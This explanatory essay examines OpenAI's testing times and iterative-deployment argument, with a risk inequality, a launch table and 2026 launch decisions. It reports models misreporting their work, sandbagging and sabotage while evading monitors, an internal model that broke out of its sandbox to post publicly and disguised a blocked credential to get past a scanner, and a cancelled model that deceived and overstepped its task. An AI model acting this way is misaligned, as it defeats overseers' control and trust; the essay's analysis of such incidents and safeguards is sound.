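Other causes explain all four cases better than a shortage of testing days. OpenAI lacked a test for the flattering update and for o3's false claims, though it was able to build one for each within months. It also overruled the people who had noticed something wrong with the update. OpenAI launched GPT-5 knowing that attacks would sometimes succeed. The long conversations are the most mixed case. Testers needed a better test and more time with each simulated user, but only real use could show how many people would depend on the answers.

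A short schedule may still have contributed indirectly. Staff rushing to finish required tests have less time to design new ones, and a vague doubt is easier to overrule when the launch is a few days away. OpenAI did not say in its accounts how long its experts had with the April update, or whether anyone asked for more time.

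## Are short tests consistent with gradual release as a safety practice?

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that it needs to learn from failures like these, because some appear only when large numbers of people use a model. That argument can justify a short test for faults that users will notice quickly and the company can undo, as happened with the flattering update to GPT-4o, but not for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI has mostly conceded this in its own safety rules.

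### OpenAI's argument

Iterative deployment is meant to keep a developer from depending on a single release going well. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described how OpenAI hoped to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A company that kept its models in the laboratory until it had built AGI would have no experience of running one with real users. OpenAI also thought a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt and write rules while the stakes were low.

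In the essay, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, so it was not arguing for light testing. It also said that the dangers of release might one day outweigh the benefits, in which case it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment.

In its April 2023 safety post, OpenAI promised rigorous testing and outside advice before every new release, but added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company therefore planned to release each system to a "steadily broadening group of people" and improve it along the way.

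OpenAI made its fullest argument for gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. It wrote that it had once imagined AGI as a sudden leap, which a developer could prepare for only by treating current models with far more caution than they seemed to need. It now expected steady progress, in which the company learns from each model how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It said it assessed models before and after release, and warned that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive for future systems".

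According to the o1 system card, tests before launch give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so OpenAI also has to monitor how people use it.

OpenAI did not describe release as a substitute for testing in any of these texts, nor did it say how long testing should take. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that testing times had shrunk, OpenAI credited automation and did not argue that the public would find whatever its testers missed. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after the main training run, which shows that long preparation and gradual release can go together.

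### Adding to tests or replacing them

If learning from release only adds to testing, the company would test as thoroughly as it would have otherwise and then keep monitoring the model after release, so a short testing period would need some other justification.

The argument supports shorter tests only if release replaces part of the testing. The company would then let through some faults that another few weeks might have caught, and rely on finding them in use. This isn't absurd. People get the benefits of the model sooner, and millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. Roughly, giving up d days of testing is worthwhile if

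q × (h × t + L) < b × d

Here q is the chance that the extra testing would have caught a serious fault, h is the harm the fault does each day, and t is the number of days from release until the company fixes it. L is the damage that nobody can undo, and b is the benefit of having the model a day earlier. For the left side to stay small, several things have to be true:

- The new model is a small step from the last one, so few serious surprises remain.
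- Any harm is limited and reversible.
- Monitoring would reveal the harm soon after it began.
- The company can withdraw or repair the model quickly.
- The company has time to apply the lesson before the next release. Otherwise the next model may have the same fault, and the harm starts again.

The inequality does not account for who bears the losses. A one-in-100 chance of $200 billion in damage, a severe harm by OpenAI's definition, is an expected loss of $2 billion. Most of that loss would fall on people outside the company, while much of the gain from an earlier launch goes to the company. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore test too little, even if it did the calculation honestly.

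### How the launches compare

The time between launches limits how much OpenAI can learn from one model before it releases the next. The table leaves out GPT-4.1, which came two days before o3, and smaller releases such as o3-mini.

| Launch | Days since the previous launch in the table | METR's testing time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 426 (since GPT-4) | None |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 122 | Two weeks, including six days with o1-preview itself |
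| o1, 5 December 2024 | 84 | Not published |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | 84 | Seven days |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 48 | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 113 | Three weeks |

After GPT-4o, OpenAI had a major launch about every three months. Even the shortest gap between launches was longer than the 20 business days in the European code of practice, so the pace of releases did not by itself rule out a longer outside test. But a new model may be finished only shortly before its launch date, leaving little time for such a test.

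OpenAI had less time to learn from each release than the gaps between releases suggest, because it starts testing the next model well before releasing it. METR was testing checkpoints of o3 by 2 April 2025, 34 days after GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI had to learn from the public's use of GPT-4.5 within those five weeks for the lessons to affect the versions METR tested. OpenAI could still have changed o3 after that, but METR's results would then have described the released model less accurately.

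Gradual release was sometimes enough. OpenAI learned that o3 made false claims about its own work, built tests for the problem and trained GPT-5 to do it less, all within 16 weeks. But it did not tell the public that its safeguards weakened in long conversations until 470 days after it released GPT-4o. By then it had released six more models: o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The company may have known about the problem earlier.

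Critics have particularly doubted that the steps between models are small. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

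The test results mostly support him. GPT-4o was a small step from GPT-4 Turbo in English text and code, but o1-preview was a new kind of model, and o3 was far better at hacking than either o1-preview or GPT-4.5. OpenAI could not have learned much about o3's hacking ability from its experience with millions of GPT-4.5 users.

Holding every model back for an extra three weeks would not have made OpenAI's releases less gradual, because the gaps between launches would have stayed the same. OpenAI could reply that long tests make the steps larger, since a company that spends six months testing each model may release fewer of them, and the public will meet each improvement as a bigger jump. This is a good argument against tests so long that they use up the people and computers needed for the next model, but a weak one against adding two or three weeks.

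OpenAI can withdraw its main models because it runs them on its own computers. This is why it could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to do so. It could not withdraw gpt-oss, because people had downloaded copies. Theft of a model would create the same problem.

Monitoring has a more mixed record. The flattery in April 2025 was obvious to users within days, but the failures in long conversations were mostly private. OpenAI has since built much faster monitoring systems for its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful investigating programs. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity, and it estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about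 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

But the models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, so these results are more a warning about future models than evidence of harm. They still weaken the case for replacing tests with monitoring.

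### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the March 2025 post but objected to its account of GPT-2. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full version at first and released larger versions in stages over the following months. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

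In 2025 OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief in sudden leaps. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and he said this approach did not depend on expecting a leap.

OpenAI's posts from 2019 support him on the main point. Six months into the process, OpenAI reported, among other things, that people could find machine-written text convincing and that it had talked to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. When it released the largest version, OpenAI said it was completing its "original staged release plan" as a test case for developers of future powerful models, even though other groups had released larger models in the meantime. The posts clearly describe a gradual release, though they don't show what everyone at the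 company privately believed about AGI.

Brundage worried more about the future. According to Nolan, he thought the post treated concerns as alarmist and required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. He thought the company would otherwise "just keep shipping", and he called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The post is less one-sided than that. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and it promised to work on protections against dangers nobody had yet seen. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the post was strong if one accepted its assumptions, but he disagreed with several of them.

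Still, the burden of proof matters when tests are short. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the hard kind of flaw from the earlier illustration, which takes a team 60 days to find on average. If the team tests for a week and finds nothing, that chance falls only to 47%. After 180 days without a finding, it falls to about 5%. A company that launches unless someone has shown a danger would launch after the clean week, while a company that must show the model is safe would keep testing, because a clean week is such weak evidence of safety. Under the first rule, shortening a test makes a launch more likely, because testers have less time to find a reason to stop.

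Some of OpenAI's decisions fit Brundage's description, such as setting GPT-4o's launch date before the final tests and releasing the update that made the model flatter users despite some testers' doubts.

### Harms that release cannot safely teach

A second group of critics accept that companies learn from release but deny that they can learn about the worst dangers this way. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which OpenAI posted on its own website, makes the basic argument that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and that it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is available, or to stop those abilities spreading. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute was harsher, describing OpenAI's approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public".

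Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the world has a 1% chance each year of a serious biological attack, and a new model doubles it. Over 113 days, the gap between o3 and GPT-5, the chance of no attack would be about 99.7% without the model and 99.4% with it. OpenAI would almost certainly see no attack in either case, so it could not tell from the absence of attacks that its model had doubled the risk.

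OpenAI would not have to wait for an attack, however, because people reach most of its models through its own services, where it can look for suspicious requests and successful jailbreaks. As it said in April 2023, this lets it respond to "the real ways people misuse our systems" as well as to imagined ones. Monitoring has this advantage over laboratory testing, but it works best against people who are careless or make many attempts. Someone who asks a few questions that look like a biology student's may get what they need before anybody notices.

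OpenAI accepted much of this criticism in the Preparedness Framework that took effect a month after the March 2025 post. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers to track most closely, and one is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but said that new risks may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". So the framework applies mainly to dangers for which L in the inequality is very large, and monitoring and quick repairs can shorten t but can't reduce L.

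This makes the rushed tests of GPT-4o look worse than other short tests, because they mostly covered dangers for which a few months of public use would reveal little about the worst outcomes. OpenAI could more easily defend a short test of tone or excessive refusals, because users report those problems by the thousand. Still, GPT-4o's low scores made the rush less serious than it would have been with o3 or GPT-5.

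### Starting with a small group

OpenAI's best evidence for its approach comes from an internal model that the public could not use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI ran its usual tests and then let some staff use the model under monitoring, where it did things that none of the tests had caught.

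In one case, researchers asked the model to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only on the company's Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a security scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running.

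OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, in the several weeks before it published its account, saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

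This case strongly supports introducing a model in stages. A longer run of the old tests would probably have missed the same behaviour, because OpenAI had designed them for models that stopped when they met an obstacle. But the case also supports the view that learning from use supplements testing, since OpenAI did not drop any tests to make room for the staff trial, and the trial added time before any wider release.

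It also shows that withdrawing something after release undoes little. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In this case the leak was a harmless improvement to a training method, but a weapon design or a stolen password would have been at least as hard to recall.

Gradual release can mean releasing a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, or releasing one model to a growing number of people. In 2023 OpenAI promised both. GPT-4o's voice feature went to a small group first, but its text version and the flattering update went straight to the general public. Releasing to a small group keeps h low while testers and monitors look for faults, so it can make up for a short laboratory test much better than a quick succession of full launches can.

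### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework includes a clause that lets competitors' behaviour affect OpenAI's own standards. Another company might release a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
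- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, a strict filter on OpenAI's model will stop fewer attacks and still inconvenience honest users. Requiring a public announcement is a useful check, because OpenAI would break its own rule if it lowered its standards quietly.

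Staying "more protective" than another company is a weak standard, because that company may have no safeguards and OpenAI would judge the overall risk itself. If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI wanted governments and companies to prevent this, so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

The clause concerns safeguards and does not allow OpenAI to shorten or skip its tests of a model's abilities. It could still shorten testing indirectly, because a company that is allowed weaker safeguards has less to test. With GPT-5, much of the outside work went into attacking the safeguards.

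Anthropic has used similar reasoning. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

### Three launches in 2026

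Three decisions in 2026 show that safety concerns can hold back an OpenAI launch.

GPT-5.6 came first. In June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The main worry was the model's skill at cyberattacks, though OpenAI rated that skill below Critical.

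OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to find jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks testing before the full launch. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ran tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

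In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Yet the preview closely resembled the release to a "steadily broadening group" that OpenAI had described in 2023. OpenAI said it would use the two weeks to learn whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. It objected mainly to the government's role in deciding who got access.

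OpenAI's own rules played a larger role with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. It had separately stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that did not involve Astra.

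On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Some of the alignment work had been going on for much longer than the delay, so those weeks don't account for all of the improvement. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group. It had accepted the delay despite competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that it did not need to slow down, and that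 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI then went further and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, and said the reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

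The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that a bad test result can override OpenAI's launch plans. It also suggests that the company kept its promise, made after the flattering update, to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch. The decision was probably easier than cancelling GPT-4o would have been, because OpenAI had other new products to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

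The cancellation does not show that the tests were long enough. A good test can quickly reveal that a model lies more often than its predecessor, just as it can reveal the easy flaw in the earlier illustration. Tests too short to find a rarer fault would not lead to a cancellation or a news story about one.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be making it. Companies still make such decisions in the United States. When reporters suggested in July that the government had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".
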